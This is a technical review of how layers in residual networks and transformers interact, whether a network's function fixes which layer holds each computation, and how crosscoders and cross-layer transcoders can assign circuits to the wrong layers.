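Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write a linear residual network with L blocks as a sum of 2ᴸ paths, one for each subset of blocks. A path through a single block is the same wherever that block sits, so the order of the blocks can affect only paths through two or more. For nonlinear networks, they use a generalization of Taylor series to obtain similar paths plus a remainder. They warn that the remainder need not shrink as higher-order terms are added, so the paths describe the network exactly only when the remainder is included.

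The linear case also shows that swapping two layers can leave the output unchanged even when the second layer depends on the first. Swapping the blocks replaces the term xAB with xBA, while running them in parallel removes that term. If each block adds 0.5 times its input, the result is 2.25x in either order but 2x in parallel.

### How strongly trained layers interact

In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured the interaction term in public checkpoints of three model families. They divided the length of δ by the length of what the later layer actually writes. This ratio is 0 for independent layers and can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage.

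They also subtracted δ from the stream after the second layer and measured the perplexity. This leaves x + gᵢ(x) + gⱼ(x), which is equivalent to running the two layers in parallel. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The table gives results for pairs of adjacent layers in five of their seven models.

| Model | Interaction at the first checkpoint | Interaction after training | Perplexity multiplied by, without δ | Perplexity multiplied by, random control |
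|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 | 0.58 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 218 | 18.6 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Adjacent layers are far from independent on average, and training makes them more dependent on each other. In Pythia-1.4B, this dependence began to increase after about 2.1 billion tokens.

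Kim and Lim also isolated the effect that appears only when three or more adjacent layers act together. For three layers, they take the result of all three, subtract the results of the three pairs, add back those of the single layers, and subtract the input. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio for six layers rose from 0.02 at the start of training to 1.23 at the end. So a layer that depended little on each neighbour separately could still depend on a combination of them, which makes it hard to predict from pairwise tests whether a computation can move several layers at once.

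For groups of three to six layers in Pythia-410M, Kim and Lim found the interactions concentrated in a band of early layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B. Using ten mathematics problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the writes of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed them strongly, but skipping one in the second half had much less effect. Layers in the second half were still about equally important for the model's predictions, so Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers do important but mostly independent work. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in most of the protein models it tested, though ESM3 was a partial exception.

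Normalization contributes to this pattern. In pre-norm models, the residual stream's norm grows with depth, and Csordás and colleagues found that the layers' writes grow more slowly. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, most layers add little relative to the stream's norm. A late write therefore changes the next layer's normalized input only slightly, which also reduces the two normalization errors described above.

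In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, leaving the layers in between unaffected. This directly tests whether the later layer uses the earlier one's output. A few pairs of layers showed an unusually large effect, and some of these pairs were far apart. In a distant pair, a computation in the earlier layer might move past its immediate neighbours with little damage, but not past the later layer that uses its output.

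### Swapping layers and running them in parallel

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped adjacent ones, without retraining, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, except when the change affected the first layer or, in Pythia, the last. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as tentative evidence that some operations commute.

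In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed longer stretches of middle layers in Llama2-7B and BERT-Large. Performance declined gradually when they ran these layers in reverse order, and more slowly when they used random orders, which preserve part of the original sequence. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one hurt performance far more. So the middle layers do different things, even though their order is somewhat flexible.

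Changing the order of the layers lowered scores faster on mathematics and reasoning problems than on commonsense tasks. Running the middle layers in parallel lowered scores most on grade-school mathematics. But Sun and colleagues averaged the outputs of the parallel layers, which divides each layer's write by the number of parallel layers. Part of the drop may therefore come from weaker writes rather than lost interactions between layers.

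Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, avoided this problem by adding up the writes. Their results for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, were:

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

The model tolerates parallel pairs over much longer stretches of layers than it tolerates full parallel execution, as we would expect if many small interactions add up. But an increase from 6.2 to 9.1 is 47%, so these networks are clearly not equivalent to the original. Running shorter stretches in parallel pairs sped up the model and kept 95% to 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks. The faster implementation also had to handle the mismatch in normalization, and averaging the MLP gains of the two layers in a pair worked better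 than keeping them separate.

These losses are much smaller than those Kim and Lim reported. They found that removing the interaction between just two layers at least doubled the perplexity. The models differ, but the choice of layers probably also matters. Calvo González and colleagues left the first and last layers in sequence. Kim and Lim report one figure per model, which doesn't separate early pairs of layers from later ones.

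Swapping two layers changes some models' predictions more than others'. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured the KL divergence between a model's predictions before and after a swap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was below 0.10 for all 31 pairs of adjacent layers, and the lowest was 0.001. In Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.10 for 18 of the 102 pairs up to three layers apart, and the lowest was 0.056. The distance between the layers also mattered. In two 152-million-parameter models that Garcia trained from scratch, swapping adjacent layers typically changed the predictions about half as much as overwriting one with a copy of the other, but swapping layers three apart was slightly worse than overwriting.

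The two identical linear blocks in the example can be swapped without any effect, yet they interact. So Garcia is wrong to argue that the interaction term between two layers must be small if they can be swapped. A low swap distance means that the two orders give similar results. Testing whether the later layer depends on the earlier one requires running the two in parallel.

Layer order matters more in some other transformers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data, using 60 datasets. Accuracy was 0.806 with the layers in their learned order, 0.650 when shuffled and 0.682 when reversed. The learned order was better than the shuffled one on 58 of the datasets.

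These experiments all move entire layers, with thousands of neurons and many heads. Moving a single neuron should usually change the output much less, but a small change would not show that the neuron's position is arbitrary, since deleting a single neuron often has little effect too. A fairer test would compare the damage from moving the neuron with the damage from deleting it.

Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, independently trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, the middle of the small model corresponded most closely to the middle of the deeper one. Corresponding stages therefore have different layer numbers in the two models but occur in largely the same order.

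## Theorems on whether the function determines the weights of each layer

The relocation conditions cover only the case where one unit moves and all other weights stay the same. A network might still have an equivalent with entirely different weights, in which other layers perform the computation. Ruling this out requires a uniqueness theorem, which states that two weight settings with the same function can differ only by known symmetries. Dahlgren and colleagues prove such a theorem for a simplified residual network.

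### Recovering the weights layer by layer

Their network starts with the input vector f₀ = x, and layer ℓ computes

f_ℓ = f_ℓ₋₁ + σ(f_ℓ₋₁W_ℓ + b_ℓ)

where σ is a polynomial that acts on each coordinate separately. All layers have width d, and neuron i of each layer adds its output directly to coordinate i. If σ is a generic polynomial of degree at least five, the function determines generic weights uniquely, as noted earlier.

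The proof idea already works for a network with one coordinate, two layers, σ(z) = z² and no biases. If the weights are a and b, then

f₁ = x + a²x²

f₂ = f₁ + (bf₁)² = x + (a² + b²)x² + 2a²b²x³ + a⁴b²x⁴

For a = 1 and b = 2, the function is x + 5x² + 8x³ + 4x⁴. Suppose we know only this polynomial. It equals f₁ + p², where f₁ has degree at most 2 and p = bf₁ is the input of the last neuron.

1. Only p² can contribute the terms 8x³ and 4x⁴. Since p has no constant term, it must be 2x² + 2x or the negative of that.
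2. Subtracting p² = 4x⁴ + 8x³ + 4x² from the function leaves f₁ = x + x².
3. Since p is 2f₁ or −2f₁, b is 2 or −2.
4. The last layer is now gone, and we repeat the argument. Subtracting x from f₁ leaves x², so a is 1 or −1.

The function doesn't determine the signs of a and b, because squaring removes them, but swapping the two values between layers changes the function. With a = 2 and b = 1, it is x + 5x² + 8x³ + 16x⁴, which differs from the original only in its last coefficient.

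The general proof applies this comparison to every coordinate. In a network with L layers and an activation of degree r, the last layer produces terms of degree up to rᴸ. The skip connection carries terms of degree at most rᴸ⁻¹, which is too low to affect the leading terms. The comparison therefore determines both f_L₋₁ and the inputs of the last layer's neurons. If the coordinates of f_L₋₁ and the constant 1 are linearly independent as functions of x, which holds for generic weights, those inputs determine W_L and b_L uniquely.

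The condition on the degree rules out the sign flips. A generic polynomial σ of degree at least five still has a cubic term after we shift its input to remove the second-highest-degree term. Flipping the sign of the input changes the sign of this cubic term, whose degree is too high for the skip connection to compensate.

### The same network without skip connections

Without skip connections, the two-layer example computes (b(ax)²)² = a⁴b²x⁴. The weights a = 1 and b = 2 give 4x⁴, and so do a = 2 and b = ½. In general, multiplying a by any nonzero c and dividing b by c² leaves the function unchanged, so the function determines only the product a⁴b².

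Generic polynomials of high enough degree rule out such rescalings, but the neurons in each hidden layer can still be reordered. The proofs are also harder. Dahlgren and colleagues cite a recent theorem for networks without skip connections that requires a degree of at least 10d² − 9d + 4 for width d, which is 26 for width 2 and about 5.9 million for width 768. With skip connections, degree five is enough for every width.

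The difference arises because the skip connection passes on f_L₋₁ itself, in fixed coordinates. Without the skip connection, we would learn only the product f_L₋₁W_L, which stays the same if we reorder the coordinates of f_L₋₁ and the rows of W_L to match.

### What a transformer adds

A transformer has several parts that this network lacks, and each one brings back symmetries.

| Missing part | Symmetries that return |
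|---|---|
| Write matrix after the activation | Reordering the neurons of each layer and, for ReLU, rescaling them |
| Embedding and unembedding | One reordering of the stream's coordinates or, if the network also has write matrices, any invertible map of the stream |
| Normalization | Moving gains into the next matrix and scaling the whole stream; the map of the stream must now be orthogonal |
| Attention | Mixing coordinates inside each head and reordering the heads |

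None of these moves a unit to another layer. But the theorem doesn't show that the list is complete for a transformer, because its proof compares the degrees of polynomials, and neither softmax nor division by the root mean square is a polynomial. The theorem on attention layers covers only one layer at a time.

Dahlgren and colleagues expect generic polynomials of high degree to reflect how networks behave in general, since polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. For ReLU, however, uniqueness fails on a set of weights with positive measure. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, give an example with one coordinate and two blocks, which add u·ReLU(vx) and then s·ReLU(tx′) to the stream, where x′ is the stream after the first block. If t, u and v are positive, negative inputs pass through unchanged, and the network multiplies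 positive inputs by

(1 + uv)(1 + st)

The result is 6x whether the first block doubles the input and the second triples it, the first triples it and the second doubles it, or each multiplies it by √6. The two neurons switch on at the same input, so the network is a chain of linear maps whenever they are active, and a factor can move from one layer to the other without changing the result.

Adding biases creates another exception. Suppose the first layer computes x′ = x + ReLU(−3x), which is never negative. A second-layer neuron ReLU(−x′ − 1) then outputs zero for every input, and small changes to its weights don't change the function the network computes. A uniqueness theorem for ReLU networks therefore has to exclude neurons that are always zero.

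### Conservation laws in training

A continuous symmetry can also affect how weights change during training. Marcotte and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A conservation law is a quantity computed from the weights that stays constant during gradient flow for any data and any starting weights.

Consider a ReLU neuron without a bias, with read vector r and write vector w. Multiplying r by a positive number s and dividing w by s doesn't change the loss L. Differentiating with respect to s at s = 1 gives

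r·∇ᵣL − w·∇_wL = 0

Gradient flow changes r at the rate −∇ᵣL and w at the rate −∇_wL, so

d/dt (‖r‖² − ‖w‖²) = −2(r·∇ᵣL − w·∇_wL) = 0

If ‖r‖² starts at 5 and ‖w‖² at 2, their difference remains 3 throughout training.

Marcotte and colleagues prove that a skip connection leaves the laws inside a block unchanged. They also prove that the only laws involving just the write matrix of one block and the read matrix of the next are constants, which carry no information. Without a skip connection, we could insert M and M⁻¹ between these two matrices, and this freedom would produce laws. The skip connection removes this freedom by forcing neighbouring layers to share a basis.

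The theorem covers residual ReLU networks that have no normalization, are trained on squared error, and have no two parallel read vectors in the later block. If the network is convolutional, its filters must be as long as the input. The researchers numerically checked two-block networks with more than one coordinate and found no additional laws involving larger sets of weights.

The theorem does not exclude laws that involve every layer. A transformer without normalization, with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, has one. Applying the derivation above to a change of basis M shows that gradient flow conserves the d × d matrix

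Σ WᵀW − Σ RRᵀ

where the first sum runs over all write matrices, including E and the output biases, and the second over all read matrices, including U. The network has one such law for the stream because all its layers share one basis.

The absence of a law also doesn't prove the absence of a symmetry, for several reasons:

- The derivation needs a continuous family of changes. Reordering neurons has no intermediate steps and produces no law, and neither would moving a neuron to another layer.
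- Some continuous symmetries add no laws. A single attention head of width 64 allows 4,096 independent directions of change in its queries and keys, but the conserved matrix QᵀQ − KᵀK has only 2,080 different entries. The other 2,016 directions are rotations.
- The laws depend on the optimizer. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found numerically that a pair of linear maps has no conservation laws unless both maps are single numbers. The pair still has all its symmetries.

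### Kinks that reveal depth

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue more directly that depth matters. In a ReLU network, the earlier layers divide the input space into regions where everything they compute is linear plus a constant. A later neuron adds a kink along a new boundary, where its own input crosses zero. The earlier layers' functions have no kink there, so no combination of them can replace the neuron. Under their conditions, one neuron can replace another in this sense only if the two have the same input up to scale and sign. They prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

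The ReLU argument compares a neuron with functions the earlier layers already compute, so adding new neurons to an earlier layer is a separate matter. With one input coordinate, this can work. Suppose the first layer computes |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(|x| − 1), which has kinks at −1 and 1. Two first-layer neurons could produce the same function, since

ReLU(|x| − 1) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

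With two input coordinates, first-layer neurons alone cannot always reproduce a deeper network's function. For example, ReLU(|x₁| + x₂ − 1) has a kink that follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 for positive x₁ and turns a corner at x₁ = 0. A first-layer neuron's kink lies along an infinite straight line and is equally strong everywhere on it, so no finite sum of these neurons can produce a kink that turns a corner.

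The corner in the second-layer neuron's boundary appears because the neuron reads the output of first-layer neurons. If its read vector had zero product with each of their write vectors, the boundary would be straight and the neuron could move to the first layer. These are the same products that appear in the relocation conditions.

Kinks in the function show which neurons depend on which, but they don't determine a neuron's layer number if the depth of the network can vary. Yamins and Nayebi also compare networks of different depths and find that neurons in one layer of the shallower network may match neurons spread over several layers of the deeper one.

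### Working backwards through a transformer

Yamins and Nayebi extend their argument to pre-norm transformers with ReLU or softplus MLPs. They compare two networks whose final stream vectors are related by an invertible linear map plus a constant. Like Dahlgren and colleagues, they identify the units of the last block, subtract their outputs and solve for the stream before that block. If each step succeeds, every neuron and head that the task requires has a match in the corresponding block of the other network. Matched heads may differ only in their internal coordinates.

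Normalization can make a step fail. Suppose the two networks contain the same neuron with opposite signs, so that one computes ReLU(z) and the other ReLU(−z). These two values differ by z. Without normalization, z is a linear function of the stream plus a constant, and the map between the two streams can absorb it. With LayerNorm, z is linear in the normalized vector but not in the stream, so it can't move into the skip path, which carries the unnormalized stream.

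The table shows their example with numbers. The neuron in network A reads the first normalized coordinate, and the neuron in network B reads the negative of that coordinate. Both neurons have write vector (1, 1), and ε is 1 to keep the numbers simple.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | (0.75, −0.75) | (1.35, −0.15) |
| After LayerNorm | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.6) |
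| Neuron's input | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Neuron's contribution | (0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0) |
| Stream after the block | (1.35, −0.15) | (1.35, −0.15) |

The final streams agree, but in network B the stream already contained an extra (0.6, 0.6) before this block. If we halve A's starting vector to (0.375, −0.375), a linear map would halve the extra amount per coordinate to 0.3, but it is 0.35, so no linear map relates the two starting streams. Part of the neuron's computation happens in this block in A and in earlier layers in B.

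The example works because writes along (1, 1) have no effect in a model that reads its stream only through LayerNorm. It therefore shows that we can't always recover the stream, but not that a useful computation has an ambiguous location.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that such failures occur only on a measure-zero set of weights, provided that the architecture doesn't force them for all nearby weights. An unknown symmetry could force them, so the proof shows that accidental failures are rare but assumes that no such symmetry exists.

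The starting point also needs a justification. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a suitable result for the last layer. Let H and H′ contain the vectors that two models of the same width pass to their unembeddings U and U′. If all output scores agree, HU = H′U′. If U′ has rank d, it has a right inverse, which we can write as U′⁺, and

H′ = HUU′⁺

so one linear map relates the two sets of vectors. This map is invertible if U also has rank d and the vectors in H span all d dimensions.

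In a pre-norm transformer, however, the unembedding receives the normalized vector, so equal scores don't determine the length of each token's final stream vector. The backward argument starts from the unnormalized stream, so connecting the two theorems requires a further step. The backward argument also doesn't cover the gated MLPs and rotary position encoding that most current models use. These results therefore don't yet prove that the function of a generic transformer determines which layer contains each neuron and head.

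### Generic weights and trained weights

Even a complete generic theorem would allow exceptions, and Dahlgren and colleagues give some in which a computation can be split between layers or moved from one to another. Their examples have two coordinates, two layers and σ(z) = z². In one, the first layer leaves x₁ unchanged and adds (αx₁)² to the second coordinate, and the second layer adds (βx₁)² to the same coordinate. The output depends only on α² + β², so if this sum is 25, α and β could be 3 and 4, 5 and 0, or any other pair on the same circle. In another, a neuron can move from the second layer to the first because the first has an unused neuron and doesn't change the moving neuron's input coordinate. Like the AND circuit that can spread over many layers, these examples need certain weights to be exactly zero.

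A measure-zero set of weights might seem irrelevant in practice. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training would favour exceptional weights, but they leave the question open. The one-coordinate network above gives such a reason. Suppose we fit it to the target

x + x² − x³ − x⁴

by minimizing the squared differences between coefficients. The network's coefficients for x³ and x⁴ are 2a²b² and a⁴b², which can't be negative, so the best possible value for both is zero. This requires a = 0 or b = 0. Matching the x² term requires a² + b² = 1. One layer therefore does all the work and the other does nothing, but it can be either layer.

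The same happens for every target with a positive coefficient for x² and negative coefficients for x³ and x⁴. A randomly chosen target thus leads to exceptional weights with positive probability, as Dahlgren and colleagues conclude from the shape of the set of functions the network can compute. The network is very small, and the example doesn't show how often large models end up near such weights.

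### Finite data and approximate equality

The uniqueness theorem for polynomial networks also assumes that two functions agree exactly on all input vectors. Two polynomials of degree four that agree at five points are identical, so a few exact measurements would be enough for the one-coordinate network. With 32 layers and an activation of degree five, the network's polynomial has degree 5³², or about 2 × 10²². The proof would recover the last layer from terms of this degree, which no experiment could measure. In a language model, every token's stream starts from one of a finite number of embedding vectors, so two models that agree on every possible text could still differ on other vectors.

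Small errors can hide the order of the layers. At x = 0.1, the one-coordinate network outputs 0.1584 with a = 1 and b = 2, and 0.1596 with the two weights exchanged, a difference of less than 1%. At x = 1, the outputs are 18 and 30. If all the data lay near zero and we accepted errors of 1%, we could not tell which layer had the larger weight.

Yamins and Nayebi give an approximate version of their theorem for networks without skip connections. Let e be the typical distance between the last-layer vectors of the two networks after the best linear map, and let K_ℓ limit how much this error can grow when we go back through layer ℓ. The share of neurons in an earlier layer of width d that have a match of accuracy θ or better is at least

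1 − e²(K₁K₂⋯)² / ((1 − θ)²d)

where the product runs over the layers in between. If every K_ℓ were 2, going back ten layers would multiply e² by about a million. For d = 4,096 and θ = 0.9, the bound would then guarantee a match only if e were below about 0.006, whereas a vector with coordinates of typical size 1 has a length of 64. The paper does not calculate these constants for any standard architecture.

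## Circuit units that span layers: crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders and parameter decomposition

Researchers who explain a trained model have to assign each mechanism to one or more layers, even when several assignments fit. Some recent tools describe a model using units that can span several layers. They learn these units by minimizing a loss function, so when two assignments fit equally well, the choice between them depends on the loss function.

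### Crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary covers a single layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which extends sparse autoencoders to many layers at once.

Lindsey and colleagues draw two consecutive layers as "almost parallel branches" with one extra connection, because both layers add their outputs to the same residual stream. The earlier layer influences the later one through the extra connection. If a computation doesn't use that connection, its neurons can be split between the two layers. Lindsey and colleagues think such cross-layer superposition could be quite natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps.

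Their second motivation is to avoid repetition. A feature that one layer writes can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and separate dictionaries would list it again at each one. In a hypothetical example, two features combine into a third over two layers. Separate dictionaries would contain 13 units in total, while an ideal crosscoder would contain three.

Let a_ℓ be a token's activation vector at layer ℓ. A crosscoder computes

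f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ a_ℓE_ℓ + b)

â_ℓ = fD_ℓ + c_ℓ

where E_ℓ and D_ℓ are a separate encoder and decoder for each layer. The vector f holds the activations of the units, which all layers share, and â_ℓ is the reconstruction of a_ℓ. Training minimizes

Σ_ℓ ‖a_ℓ − â_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σ_ℓ ‖D_ℓ,ᵢ‖

where D_ℓ,ᵢ is the vector that unit i writes at layer ℓ. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that keeps most units inactive, and λ sets its strength.

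The penalty adds up the lengths of a unit's write vectors, so a unit with write vectors of length 1 at four layers is penalised as much as four equally active units that each cover one layer. If the penalty instead used the length of the four vectors joined into one, which is √4 = 2 rather than 4, the loss would favour units that cover many layers.

### What a crosscoder found in an 18-layer model

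Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 sparse autoencoders, one per layer. The crosscoder had a much lower loss with the same total number of units, but at large training budgets it used compute about half as efficiently as the separate autoencoders. Its greatest advantage came when describing the whole model at once, because a unit that covers many layers counts only once.

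The result shows that different layers contain much of the same information. Skip connections alone would cause some of this overlap, so a unit that covers ten layers does not necessarily describe a computation that all ten share.

The lengths ‖D_ℓ,ᵢ‖ show how strongly each unit appears at each layer. Most units peaked at one layer and faded before and after it, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many had substantial lengths at most or even all layers. Lindsey and colleagues also trained crosscoders whose units could each cover only K adjacent layers. The loss changed fairly steadily as K rose from 1 to 18, so no span stood out as the natural one.

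The direction of a unit's write vector usually drifted from layer to layer, even where the vector stayed long, although it was much more stable than chance. All layers share one basis, so a change of coordinates can't explain this drift. The model must add something in a new direction when the unit is active, or remove part of what was there. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the skip connections do not simply relay these features. A smaller experiment trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Units present in both had only weakly similar directions in the two places, so the MLP seems to copy many features along a different axis, which may be one cause of the drift.

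We would expect cross-layer superposition to make a feature grow gradually over several layers, but Lindsey and colleagues caution that such growth has other explanations. For example, one layer could produce the feature on its own and the next could amplify it. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the stream after layer 5 and strength 2 after layer 6. Layer 6 may have computed its share from the same inputs as layer 5, or it may have read layer 5's output and doubled it. The crosscoder would show the same profile in both cases. To tell them apart, we could hide layer 5's output from layer 6. Layer 6 would still add 1 if it computed its share from the same inputs, but it would add nothing if it was amplifying layer 5's output.

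### Units that cover many layers but depend on few

A crosscoder unit can write to many layers while its activation depends on only a few. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured these two properties separately in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 units on eight positions in the middle layers of four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters.

To measure how widely a unit writes across layers, they divided the sum of its eight decoder lengths by the largest of them. To measure how widely it reads, they set the crosscoder's input from each layer in turn to zero, measured the relative change in the unit's activation, and divided the sum of these changes by the largest. Both scores range from 1, for a single layer, to 8, for equal use of all layers. In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 for writing and about 2 for reading.

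Demou and colleagues conclude that only one or two layers effectively drive each unit. However, a score of 2 can come from a unit that depends equally on two layers, or from one whose activation falls by 90% without one layer and by about 13% without each of the other seven.

The score also describes the crosscoder rather than the model. Suppose a feature has the same strength along some direction at layers 5 and 6. An encoder that reads only layer 5, one that reads only layer 6 and one that averages the two all produce the same activation. They also have the same loss, because the sparsity penalty covers only the decoder. The reading score would be 1 for the first two and 2 for the third. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model computes the feature in one layer. Demou and colleagues similarly observe that shifting a unit's weights between layers doesn't change the loss if the reconstructions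 stay the same.

Their version of the crosscoder, the fmxcoder, builds the encoders and decoders of all layers from shared factors. During training, it also sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5%. A unit that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is zeroed, so training favours units that read several. The average reading score in Pythia-410M roughly doubled, but the shared factors alone did not raise it.

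The new units were also more useful in some ways. A language model judged that 3,319 of the new units for Gemma 2 2B responded to a shared meaning, such as US states and cities, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. But spreading units over more layers did not improve every result. The average score for detecting text categories was 81.9 with shared factors alone, 73.0 with random masking added and 51.2 for the standard crosscoder. Each figure comes from a single training run. The model being analyzed was the same throughout, so the differences in how many layers a unit depends on come entirely from the tool.

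### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder differs from an autoencoder in that it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. It therefore models a computation and not only the contents of a vector. The units of a cross-layer transcoder read the stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use the equations

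f_ℓ = JumpReLU(x_ℓE_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ≤ℓ fₖDₖ→ℓ

where x_ℓ is the stream vector at layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU outputs zero for any input below a learned threshold. The loss adds the squared prediction errors of all layers to the sparsity penalty

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖D_ℓ,ᵢ‖ · f_ℓ,ᵢ)

The sum runs over all units, c is a constant, and D_ℓ,ᵢ is now all of a unit's write vectors joined into one vector.

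Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with these predictions and call the result a replacement model. Their largest one for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they also add the remaining errors back and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, which makes the outputs match exactly. They stress that the replacement may still use different mechanisms from the original. When they perturbed units, the effects were generally consistent with their circuit diagrams, with some deviations.

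The layer where a unit writes depends on which MLP outputs it helps predict, but the layer where it reads can be arbitrary. In the earlier example with four coordinates, neuron A reads a coordinate that no layer changes. If A is in layer 2, a unit that writes only to the output of the second MLP can predict A's output perfectly by reading this coordinate at either layer 1 or layer 2. The penalty is the same in both cases.

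A cross-layer transcoder can also place a computation earlier than the model could. If we ignore attention, the second MLP's output is a function of x₂, which is itself a function of x₁. A unit that reads x₁ can therefore be trained to predict the second MLP's output without using the first MLP's result. This works exactly in the earlier example, where two neurons that read x directly can reproduce the second-layer neuron ReLU(|x| − 1). With more inputs, such a shortcut often can't work for every vector, but the transcoder only has to fit the activations in its training data.

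### A two-step circuit described as one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this problem in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known. The model takes four inputs a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first MLP has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

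The second MLP has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a differs from b, either e or f is 1, and if c differs from d, either g or h is 1. The sum e + f + g + h is therefore 2 only if both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the stream.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 units per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it predicted both MLP outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer units. Eight first-layer units worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which i is 1, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at the same time. The other four activated when one of the pairs was equal. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, recovered the second step.

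A simplified version of the lookup table shows how this works and where it fails. The unit ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Three similar units cover the other inputs where i is 1, and the sum of the four units predicts i.

| Input (a, b, c, d) | i in the two-step model | Prediction of the one-step units |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
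| (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The two agree on all 16 training inputs but not on the last row, where a has an unusual value. In the original model, e is then 2, which is enough to activate i on its own.

This ambiguity differs from a weight symmetry, which preserves the output for every input and leaves each neuron's computation in its layer. The replacement model has different units that compute differently, and it matches the MLP outputs only on data like its training data. It can place i at layer 1, but that doesn't mean the transformer could. Neuron i fails the conditions for relocation because it reads exactly what the first MLP writes. If we moved it into the first MLP, it would read e, f, g and h before any neuron had written them, and it would never be active.

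### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The paper attributes the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), a first-layer unit that writes 1 to both e and g has a combined write vector of length √2 ≈ 1.41. If the unit also writes 1 to i in the second layer, the length rises to √3 ≈ 1.73. Before the tanh, the extra write adds 0.32 to the penalty, whereas a separate second-layer unit would add 1. The tanh makes the extra write's penalty even smaller in comparison, because it flattens large values. Some transcoders instead limit the number of active units, and the extra write doesn't increase that number.

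Adding up the lengths for each layer separately, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders, would remove this discount. The extra write would then add 1 to the penalty, the same as a separate unit, so the penalty would no longer favour the shortcut for that reason, but it wouldn't discourage it either. The researchers proposed this change but did not test it. In a public discussion of the work, a reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how active units were distributed over the layers. Another proposal is to let each unit write only to the next few layers, which would rule out long shortcuts but not short ones.

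The evidence from language models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active units as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the model's top prediction came from units in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution grew roughly in proportion to depth. Even a faithful cross-layer transcoder would shift some units towards early layers, because it represents a feature that persists over many layers as one unit in the first of those layers.

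A case study of Gemma 2 2B gives more specific evidence. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model correctly predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders contained units that were active on lists of present-tense verbs. These units also responded to 11 of 20 newly written verb lists and to none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these units, and its circuit looked like a memorized sequence. The per-layer transcoders therefore suggest an explanation that involves general grammar, while the cross-layer transcoder suggests one that involves almost none. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the true circuit and that the per-layer transcoders could be the ones that are wrong. The suppression result makes this less likely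 for the verb units, because it shows that the direction they represent affects the model's output.

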